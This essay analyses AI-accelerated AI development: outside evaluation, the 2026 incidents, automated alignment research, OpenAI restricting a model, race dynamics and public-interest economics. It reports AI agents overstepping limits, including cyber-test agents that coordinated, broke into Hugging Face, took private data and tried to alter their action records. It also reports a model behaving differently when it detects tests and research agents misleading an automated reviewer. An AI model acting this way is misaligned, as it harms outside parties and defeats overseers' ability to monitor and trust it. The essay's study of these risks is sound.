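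METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show that outsiders can examine unreleased models in depth, but METR had that access only because Anthropic invited it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own staff's. Chan, Winter and colleagues want governments to consider requiring such access, including independent tests before a company starts using a model internally. They also suggest standard reports on automation, oversight and incidents.

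The incidents of 2026 are the best evidence that a company's internal models can harm people outside it. In July, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests that each was supposed to complete in isolation. The agents instead coordinated, gained internet access without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, where they obtained private information. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. The same month, Anthropic published an investigation of three real-world incidents in its own cybersecurity evaluations. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised behaviour by agents during cyber testing. In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour and promised to publish such reports regularly.

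Agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to find and exploit weaknesses, so we can't infer from the incidents how often an agent debugging training code would do something similar. But the incidents do suggest that the risk can begin before a company releases a model. OpenAI later wrote, in its account of Astra's development, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If that's right, those products had better safeguards than some of OpenAI's own research environments. OpenAI has since extended its internal monitoring, which had covered only the work it considered riskiest.

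Outside testing doesn't guarantee safety either. Rodriguez says that outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

### Why speed could matter if models are equally safe

Faster progress may not add risk if each model is as safe as the last. Suppose ten generations of models lie between today's AI and some much more capable system, and each generation has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. The total risk is about 10 percent whether the ten generations take ten years or two, though at the faster pace both the risk and the benefits come sooner.

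The argument therefore also has to assume that time itself makes people safer, which is plausible. OpenAI spent weeks rebuilding its research environments after the Hugging Face incident, and with more time between models, a company can apply such lessons to the next one. If learning from each generation cuts the risk of the next by a tenth, ten generations carry a total risk of about 6 percent instead of 10. A developer that moves too fast to learn would not get that reduction.

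Society also needs time to adapt, and AI doesn't speed up all of the necessary work equally. Chan, Winter and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could help design both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer vaccines. The imbalance may be smaller in cybersecurity, where attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. They advise preparing early the defences that take time to put in place, such as medical countermeasures, emergency plans and legal limits on how governments use AI.

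More internal use also creates more chances for something to go wrong. If one in ten million agent actions causes serious harm, a company whose agents take a billion actions a month can expect about 100 harmful events a month. At ten billion actions, it can expect about 1,000 with the same model. Better monitoring could offset this increase only if it stopped nine in ten of the events that would otherwise get through.

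### Agents that do safety research

The main reply to this argument is that AI can also speed up safety research. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for building automated researchers, though it also wrote in its September report that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Fortune (2026) reports that some people outside OpenAI hope for a breakthrough in alignment, but many safety experts doubt that it would match the speed-up in capabilities.

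The most detailed evidence for the reply comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The paper covers ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to test for, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open model.

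The agents started from a survey of earlier research, then spent up to 48 hours proposing methods, testing them and sharing their results. Each method could use one chip for about 30 minutes. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

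As in Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors, each method was scored by how much of a gap it closed. Here the gap was between the model's original score on a test and a perfect one. Each behaviour had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 90, 60 and 0 percent of the gap on three tests has an ordinary average of 50 percent but a geometric mean of zero. To score well, the agents therefore had to find methods that worked on all of the tests.

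The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times as large, and, in most cases, in longer conversations with an automated auditor. But in two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average, and cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a researcher. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point didn't improve their results. However, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result came from about 150 attempts. The agents' advantage may be that they can try many reasonable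 methods cheaply.

Chen and colleagues also used a somewhat weaker model to align a stronger one, which is closer to what a frontier developer would need. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65 percent on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the model Anthropic released. The result is promising, but the agent had been improving its score on that same audit, which covered only the ten chosen behaviours.

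### Whether safety is as easy to check as capability

Chen and colleagues chose safety problems that resemble capability problems because the agents could quickly test whether a method had worked. The earlier experiment with weak supervisors also allowed quick testing, but its method didn't transfer cleanly to production models.

Many safety problems are harder to measure than capability. Some failures have no test because nobody has seen them yet. Others are so rare that testing for them takes a great deal of work. An improvement from 50 to 60 percent on a capability test shows up clearly in a few hundred tasks. But to be 95 percent confident that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 tasks, a company needs about 30,000 tasks without a single failure. If the failure appears only when an agent works for a full day, the test takes 30,000 days of agent work for one version of the model.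 Chen and colleagues therefore expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability, although they don't expect it to stop improving.

The model may also behave differently when it detects a test, as Astra often did. A model that solves a mathematics problem in a test has the ability to solve it, but a good score on an honesty test could come from an honest model or from one that detected the test.

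Agents may cheat while doing safety research. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved their methods. None of the cheating produced a winning method. The true number could be higher, since another Claude model did the checking and might have missed an agent that tried harder to avoid detection.

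Capability research also has problems without clear tests, such as deciding which research direction will matter in two years. But a developer can leave those problems to people, automate the rest and still build a more capable model. Safety researchers have less freedom to skip what they can't measure, because one undetected failure could cause a disaster. So AI will probably speed up a large part of safety research, but a model's safety is more likely to depend on the part that AI doesn't speed up.

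### What happened when OpenAI restricted one model

If safety work falls behind, a company can slow its capability work until safeguards catch up. OpenAI tried this in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity concerns.

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The compute going to reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new rules.

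On August 7, OpenAI added restrictions for Astra alone, because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the number of chips used for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent. The number used for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the fall.

These percentages also mean that the total number of chips fell by only about 2 percent. For every 100 chips that had been used for Astra-class models, about 293 must have been used for others. The first group fell to 41 and the second rose to 343, so the total went from 393 to 384.

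The evidence covers only one week, one company and the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. Compute use is also an imperfect measure of progress, since researchers may have learned less from the experiments on older models than from the ones they replaced. Still, the July restrictions on the shared research environment reduced total compute use, while the restriction on one model mostly moved the work elsewhere. One would expect this when a company has already paid for its chips and has plenty of other experiments waiting.

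The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that this happened at a company that wanted its restriction to work. A government that restricted a single model could expect at least as much switching to other models, and researchers could later apply what they learned on those models to the restricted one.

Whether that makes the limit a failure depends on its purpose. If the aim is to reduce the danger of running Astra in poorly protected environments, cutting its compute by more than half helps, whatever happens to the other chips. But limiting one model does very little to keep AI research as a whole from moving too fast for safety work. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest measures that could apply more broadly, such as limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period or allowing further development only if monitoring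 is adequate. They also warn that a government could misuse such powers to hold back every company except a favoured one.

Substitution could be useful if the compute moves to safety work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that if automated research crosses a danger threshold, governments should give companies incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure the benefits of slowing AI this way would outweigh the downsides. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its new secure environments first, but it hasn't published how much of the compute moved from Astra went to safety and how much to making other models more capable.

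## Competition between AI companies

OpenAI's competitors were free to continue at full speed while OpenAI restricted Astra. A company that slows down for longer than a few weeks has to consider what its competitors will do in that time. A company with the best models might also use them to build the next ones sooner and pull further ahead.

### How a lead could grow

A frontier developer can use a new model before anyone else can buy it. If the model speeds up research, the developer reaches the next one sooner and gets a head start with that one too. Mink points out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that a leader can also spend heavily on inference, as OpenAI does for its researchers. People who have spent months learning to direct a model keep some of that advantage after it goes on sale. But OpenAI's figures include no comparison with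 competitors, so they don't show that its lead is growing.

The head start can last months. Anthropic's research staff were using Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, but Anthropic withheld it from general release in April. The public first got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, at least ten weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview. One of the models METR examined had finished training in July and was still unreleased in early November. Staff may have started using it some time after training ended, because Anthropic sometimes delays internal use too.

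Anthropic's competitors use AI too, so METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled doesn't mean that Anthropic is moving twice as fast as they are. Its lead depends on how much better its best internal model is than the models competitors have. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff rated themselves twice as productive with its best internal model as they had with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If staff account for a third of research effort, as in the rough calibration above, doubling their productivity raises total effort by about 25 percent. In three months, Anthropic would then do as much research as a competitor whose best model was about as good as Mythos 5 would do in 3.75 months, so its lead would grow by about three weeks.

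This is a very rough estimate based on unreliable ratings. The lead grows only if competitors cannot recover all of those three weeks by copying the leader.

### What the rankings show

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model since has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with models leading for a median of about seven weeks.

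These numbers make it look as if companies overtook one another more often than they did, because a company can also replace its own model. OpenAI ranked first on Epoch AI's scores for about seven months from April 2025, with o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, although xAI's Grok 4 tied with o3 in July. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then led for 23 days. OpenAI returned to first place in December and stayed there for six months.

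OpenAI's lead fluctuated. Its best model was ahead of the best model from any other company by 2.9 points in August 2025, 1.3 in December, 2.4 in March 2026 and 5.0 in April, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. Less than seven weeks later, Claude Fable 5 had roughly caught up. ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 led by one point, while another edition of Epoch AI's table puts it 0.3 points behind. Most of these differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

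Anthropic was also using Mythos Preview internally when OpenAI's public lead was largest, so OpenAI may not have been ahead in April. Public rankings compare only released models, so they don't show any lead a company may have in its internal models.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, provide another test because they should fall further behind if internal use helped the leading companies pull away. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the average lag had grown from three months in an October 2025 analysis to four months since January 2026. This is consistent with a growing lead, but one month is a small change. The lag also depends on how one measures it. For example, the average gap was 8 points, which would take about seven months to close at 14 points a year.

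Public data so far show no company pulling away from its competitors since coding agents became widely used. These data are much stronger evidence against a large lead in released models than against a lead of a few months in unreleased ones.

### Why leads are hard to keep

When a company sells a model, competitors can study what it does well or train on its output, as MiniMax did with Claude. Researchers also change employers and take their experience with them. Once a company has shown that a method works, others can stop spending compute on the alternatives.

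Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, which suggests it was concerned that competitors could use its methods.

A company can slow these leaks by publishing less and releasing models later. That costs it revenue, which it needs for chips, and gives competitors a chance to win its customers. A leader with enough money from investors could accept this for a while, so the strongest case for a growing lead is a company that keeps its best models to itself. Anthropic recently paused general releases of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The pause may reduce misuse by customers, but it also lengthens Anthropic's head start if its researchers keep using those models.

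### Why two companies might both go too fast

Even if no company pulls far ahead, the fear that one will can affect them all. Suppose companies A and B share a market worth 20 units. They get 10 each if they move at the same speed, but if only one speeds up, it gets 16 and the other gets 4. Each company that speeds up also adds an expected loss from accidents of 3 units for A and 3 for B. The table gives A's payoff first.

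| | B slows down | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 10, 10 | 1, 13 |
| A speeds up | 13, 1 | 4, 4 |

Both companies do better if both slow down, getting 10 each, than if both speed up, getting 4 each. If B slows down, A gets 13 by speeding up and 10 by slowing down. If B speeds up, A gets 4 by speeding up and 1 by slowing down. A therefore gains 3 units by speeding up whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Because each company ignores the loss it imposes on the other, both speed up and end with 4.

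Verification can change this. Suppose each company agrees to slow down for as long as the other does, and inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a secret speed-up in time for the other company to respond. A cheater who gets caught ends up with 4 instead of 13, so cheating is worth 13 − 9*p* on average. If *p* is above one-third, that is less than the 10 each company gets when both keep the agreement.

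Inspections have to be more reliable if a lead grows by itself. If the company that speeds up alone eventually takes 19 units of the market instead of 16, undetected cheating is worth 16, and inspectors must catch it more than half the time. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* makes the related point that being first could matter much more in AI than in most technologies, because a strong feedback loop could turn a short lead into an enormous one. However, the essay expresses doubt that this would happen while compute is the limiting resource.

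Fear of accidents can keep companies from speeding up, even without inspectors. A company gains 6 units of the market by speeding up alone. If it expects to lose 7 units to accidents caused by its own speed-up, it does better by slowing down, whatever its competitor does. But both companies have to expect losses this large. If company B still expects to lose only 3 units, it speeds up and takes most of the market while company A slows down.

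Each company may also want to do the same as the other. Suppose the first to speed up causes a loss of 8 for both, and the second adds only 1 more to that loss. A company that speeds up alone then gets 8, less than the 10 it gets if both slow down. But a company that slows down alone gets −4, less than the 1 it gets if both speed up. Each would therefore want to keep an agreement to slow down if it trusted the other to keep it, but neither would want to slow down first.

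### Anthropic's changed pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to be transparent and to match competitors' safety efforts.

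Kaplan's reasoning resembles company A's when A expects company B to speed up. But in the example, A's restraint would still help other people, because accident losses are half as large when only one company speeds up. Kaplan's claim requires a further assumption, such as that a less careful company would take Anthropic's place, or that the danger depends on the fastest company rather than on how many are racing. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the fact that Anthropic would lose its position if it paused.

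In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer would mainly change which company leads. It expected to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. A coordinated pause would require developers in several countries to agree on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Verifying it would be hard because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

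The offer is consistent with the examples in which verification or trust makes restraint stable, but it requires little of Anthropic while no such verification system exists. Nolan notes that Anthropic had filed confidential paperwork for its share sale the week before, and that critics accuse it of using safety to slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects the accusation. A company can be right that a rule is needed even if it benefits from the rule, so Anthropic's motives alone don't show whether it is right.

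### The staff letter and the call to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, similarly describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They include Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

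The letter is good evidence that many people inside the companies feel trapped by competition, but it doesn't show that most employees do. It is also a request for the ability to slow down later rather than for a slowdown now.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September, calling for slower progress. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he also wanted limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety, and possibly checkpoints where developers would need evidence that a model is safe before advancing or deploying it.

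Several competitors broadly agreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Companies would then still be racing to develop AI internally. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed a slowdown.

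Competitors readily matched the step that helps with verification, but none of these replies committed a company to a particular slower pace. The example predicts roughly this, since a company gives up little by accepting inspectors before anyone agrees to a limit. Even inspections conflict with competition, though, because an inspector who sees enough to detect a secret speed-up may also see the methods that make a company faster. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

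### A slowdown without an agreement

In November, Anthropic reported that it had decided on its own to postpone the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued.

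In the simplest version of the example, no company would do this. OpenAI's training pause is a similar exception, but it followed an incident, and Amodei says Anthropic's delay did not. Anthropic may expect accidents to harm it more than the example assumes. The delay may also serve its business. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article, points out that Anthropic's prospectus had already described a delay of more than a month to protect the new model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. This protects the public from thieves, but it also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Some critics suspect that Anthropic simply missed its schedule, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it did.

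Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models' capabilities. It can still use the model for safety and security research during that time. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

A 14-day wait before researchers can use a new model would probably slow research only a little. If a developer trained a better model every six weeks, and each made research 25 percent faster than the last, the wait would slow research by about 7 percent, because researchers would be using the older model a third of the time. A 60-day wait would slow it by about 27 percent, because each model would have a successor before researchers could use it. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an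 hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also encourage restraint. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In the example, any reward for slowing down worth more than 3 units would change a company's choice. Amodei thinks this "race to the top" works best when Anthropic leads, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race on capability as well as safety. Better recruitment probably can persuade companies to change practices when doing so is fairly easy, but it is much less clear that it could make up for losing several months of progress.

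### The case against slowing down

Anthropic warns that a slowdown could make things worse if it hands the lead to less careful developers. This is one of the better arguments against a pause by a single company, but its strength depends on who would take over. The serious incidents of 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the current leaders may not be safer than whoever would replace them. In one set of tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of 19 unsanctioned actions, according to Freedom Bunker.

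The same concern applies to countries. Anthropic argues in a paper on the US and China that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, argues that a comfortable lead allows caution, while a close race would push everyone to ignore safety. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) thinks a global pause would require China's agreement and that China is unlikely to give it.

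A lead is useful for safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 months. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, a single six-week delay across the US industry would use up about a fifth of the average lead. The loss would be smaller if they depend on learning from American models, because slower progress in the US would then slow them too. Repeated delays could use up the whole lead, so the risk of losing it is a stronger argument against a long pause by the US alone than against a short delay.

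Competition between companies also limits the power of each one. If one company's internal models were years ahead, customers couldn't get anything comparable elsewhere, and outsiders would struggle to check how the company used them. A coordinated slowdown could protect the leading companies from new competitors. Freedom Bunker reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told AI companies to police themselves without a "cartel". It also reports that the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam thinks rules written for companies with large legal teams would shut out everyone else.

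These objections apply less to a waiting period on internal use than to an agreement to delay products. A waiting period reduces the leader's head start with its own model, and it could exempt smaller developers whose models don't advance the frontier. Delaying releases while research continues at full speed increases that head start, because the leader keeps using its best model while competitors and customers wait.

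## Whether the companies' gains match the public interest

A company that speeds up its research to stay ahead can profit even if the public would be better off with slower progress. It can also move more slowly than is best for the public, because it collects only part of the value it creates. Economists therefore distinguish a project's private return, which goes to the company and its investors, from its social return, which includes everyone's gains and losses.

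### Why a company may choose the wrong speed

When a company decides how fast to develop AI, it considers its revenue, its valuation and its lead. It has less reason to consider benefits it can't charge for, such as the help people get from a free chatbot, or costs it doesn't pay, such as retraining workers whose skills have lost value and the sales its competitors lose. If a developer wins a customer by being first, its revenue rises, but the customer might have got a similar service from a competitor a few weeks later.

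Suppose a company can release its next model on schedule, three months early or six months early. Its own gain is 0, 4 or 3 units respectively, falling at six months because rushing is expensive, so it chooses three months. The table adds the benefits and harms to everyone else from each three months of earlier release.

| | On schedule | 3 months early | 6 months early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own gain | 0 | 4 | 3 |
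| Total if others gain 5 and lose 2 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Total if others gain 2 and lose 7 | 0 | −1 | −7 |
| Total if others gain 3 and lose 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

If others gain 5 and lose 2, the company is too slow, because being six months early would be best overall. If they gain 2 and lose 7, it should not have hurried at all. If they gain 3 and lose 3, it makes the right choice even though it ignores everyone else. The choice would still be right if both numbers were 30, so large losses to the public don't by themselves prove that a company is moving too fast.

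All of these numbers measure the effect of having the model sooner. Having it three months sooner could be worth very little even if AI is enormously valuable.

### What consumers gain

The best measurements of benefits that companies don't charge for concern consumers. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated the consumer surplus from AI tools in the United States, meaning the value people get beyond what they pay. In March 2026, they surveyed about 1,900 users, asking each whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The share who refused each offer indicates how much users value the tools.

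The average was $124.50 a month. Across 115 million adult users, that is $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total for July 2026 at $183 billion.

A minority of users account for much of this value. The median user would have accepted about $11 to go a month without AI, while about 12 percent refused even $500. Valued at only $500 each, that 12 percent contribute $60 of the $124.50 average. If everyone valued AI as little as the median user, the total would be about $16 billion. The average is the right figure for calculating a total, but it depends on answers to a hypothetical question that people may never have considered before. It could also be too low, since the calculation ignores any value above $500.

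Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion consumer surplus with estimated worldwide consumer revenue of only $14.2 billion in 2025. They also cite the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators captured only around 3 percent of the social returns from major technological advances in the late twentieth century. If AI is similar, the public gets most of the benefit of each advance, and companies may invest too little in research.

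Consumer revenue is only part of what motivates developers. Businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue, and investors pay for profits they expect many years from now. The race for the lead also encourages companies to spend more than their share of today's benefits would justify. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in the value that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude get, possibly because the typical user can easily replace one with another. It matters little to these users which company is first, though being first may be worth billions to the company.

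### Whether these benefits require faster research

The surplus estimate compares having AI with having none, so the value of faster research has to be estimated separately. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the value per user rose by $26.50 a month, or about $37 billion a year across all users. If better models caused the whole increase, getting the same improvement three months sooner would have been worth about $9 billion to American consumers. This is a rough upper estimate, because part of the increase probably came from people finding more uses for AI.

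The next few months don't fit the assumption well. Better models, including Claude Fable 5, came out between March and July 2026, yet the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that value per user fell slightly. Total value still rose by about $11 billion because more people used AI. This is limited evidence that wider use added more value than frontier progress did in that period. But new users may value AI less than earlier ones, which would lower the average even if better models helped everybody. Also, three-quarters of the users in the March survey had no paid subscription, so many of them may not have had the newest models.

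Falling prices depend more directly on research. A business that spent $1,000 a month on Claude Haiku 5.5's predecessor could process the same text with the new model for $250. If the new model is at least as good, the price of that capability has fallen by at least 75 percent. But a developer can use the same gain in efficiency either to make existing capabilities cheaper or to produce a more capable model, so prices could keep falling even if the frontier advanced more slowly. Competition also pushes prices down, because open models follow closely enough to limit how long a developer can charge a high price for the same capability.

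The survey leaves out science and medicine, where the benefits could be much larger. One of the best-documented examples is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, for which two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold is specialised, so it is weak evidence for the value of racing to build better general models. OpenAI expects automated research to lower the cost of advanced intelligence, help secure critical infrastructure and produce new defences against dangerous AI. These benefits are plausible but have not been documented.

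Slow steps outside AI also limit the value of developing AI faster. If finding a drug takes two years and testing it takes eight, a model that halves the search time brings the drug to patients in nine years instead of ten. Getting that model three months earlier brings the drug forward by at most three months. That could be decisive for someone with a fatal disease, and it adds up across millions of patients. But hospitals and regulators might save more time by learning to use existing models well.

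Faster AI research could also bring little benefit outside the field if AI improves mainly at the narrow capabilities that Cunningham and colleagues describe, such as optimising code. A developer might then gain a valuable lead while the public noticed little change.

### Costs that rise with speed

The harms of faster development are harder to measure, and the case for them rests mostly on argument rather than data. Some would occur at any pace. If a technology eventually replaces a job, the worker has to find a new one whether that happens in 2028 or 2033. Speed adds to the total harm only if people and institutions adapt less well when changes come close together.

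A simple assumption is that the cost per year rises with the square of the pace of change. Ten changes spread over ten years would then cost 1 unit a year, or 10 in total, while the same changes over five years would cost 4 units a year, or 20 in total. Costs could rise this way if training centres had a fixed number of places and older workers could no longer retire before their skills became obsolete. Nobody has estimated such a curve for AI. In the March survey, 20 percent of users considered job automation very or somewhat likely, but this measures expectations rather than losses.

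There is better evidence that institutions adapt slowly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes governance, evaluation methods and education as struggling to match the pace of AI. The dates in the law are more concrete evidence. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), independent audits of frontier developers begin in January 2028 at the earliest. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If both happen on time, the automated researcher, which is the technology that most needs auditing, may arrive before the state has seen any audit reports.

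Another possible harm is concentrated power. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic warns that this path brings risks of authoritarian surveillance and manipulation campaigns tailored to individuals. A government or company that wants to do something harmful today needs many people to cooperate, and some of them refuse or talk to journalists. It would need fewer if AI did their work. The argument is sensible, but nobody has measured how much the risk rises when research goes twice as fast.

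Severe accidents could outweigh everything else. The incidents of 2026 were far too small to show how likely a disaster is. Goldstein argues that Anthropic has understated the dangers. He lists new biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks that adapt on their own, but gives no probabilities for them.

Even a small added risk of disaster could outweigh the benefits of getting more capable AI sooner. If getting it three months sooner raised the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the expected cost would be $10 billion, slightly more than the $9 billion benefit to consumers in the rough calculation above. That calculation leaves out benefits to businesses, science and other countries, so the added risk needed to cancel out all the benefits may be several times higher. But careful people could disagree about the risk by far more than that, and no available evidence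 would settle who is right.

The company would also count too little of the loss. Its owners can lose at most what the company is worth, which for Anthropic was close to $1 trillion after a funding round in 2026. In this example, they would have a financial reason to count at most $1 billion of the $10 billion expected cost, though they and their employees may also care about other people's losses.

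### Who should set the pace

Anthropic and OpenAI both say the public should have more influence over the pace of AI development. Anthropic wrote in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that society and alignment research could keep up. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company promised to spend the following months asking governments, researchers and competitors whether a coordinated slowdown could work.

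OpenAI goes further on public consent, believing that advanced AI "must be democratically governed". It believes that the benefits of automated research don't necessarily justify pursuing rapid self-improvement, and that this decision should depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. OpenAI's chief scientist also called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

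OpenAI has chosen a date for its automated researcher without democratic approval. The company can reply that no democratic process for approving such a date exists, and that publishing its progress helps create one. That is a fair answer for now, but it will become less convincing if the deadline gets close and the only real choice left to the public is how to respond to a finished system.

Others prefer to leave the pace to the companies. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reports that President Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" in the industry. He and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both oppose a slowdown. The best case for this view is that a government can misjudge the costs too, and that the people who lose most from delay, such as future patients, are hard to identify and rarely organise. The US government does sometimes intervene, however. Goldstein reports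 that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns it didn't define.

Some critics distrust the warnings. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think Anthropic's call was genuine and believed Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. He was also not very concerned, because he thought more AI-written code suggested a helpful tool rather than a great leap. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said the big companies were jumping on a "hype train".

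If the danger is exaggerated, the public faces less harm and a slower pace is harder to justify. If the danger is real, the public needs protection even if Anthropic benefits from talking about it, but that benefit is another reason not to let Anthropic write the rules. Giansiracusa said in June that a slowdown had "zero chance" of happening. Anthropic's later decision to delay training its next model is some evidence against his view of the company's motives, though the industry as a whole has still not agreed to slow down.

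### What state laws require for internal models

Making a company pay for the damage it causes, the obvious remedy in economics, can backfire when the company isn't also paid for large benefits to others. In the earlier example, suppose others gain 10 and lose 10 for each three months that the model is released early. Releasing it three months early is still the best choice overall. But if the company had to pay 10 for the damage and received nothing for the benefit, it would lose 6 by hurrying. It would therefore release the model on schedule, leaving everyone together 4 units worse off. A government setting such a charge needs to know a lot about both the damage and the benefits.

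Existing laws are mostly meant to provide information. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* put their main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. Illinois uses the same thresholds. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

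| Rule | California | New York | Illinois |
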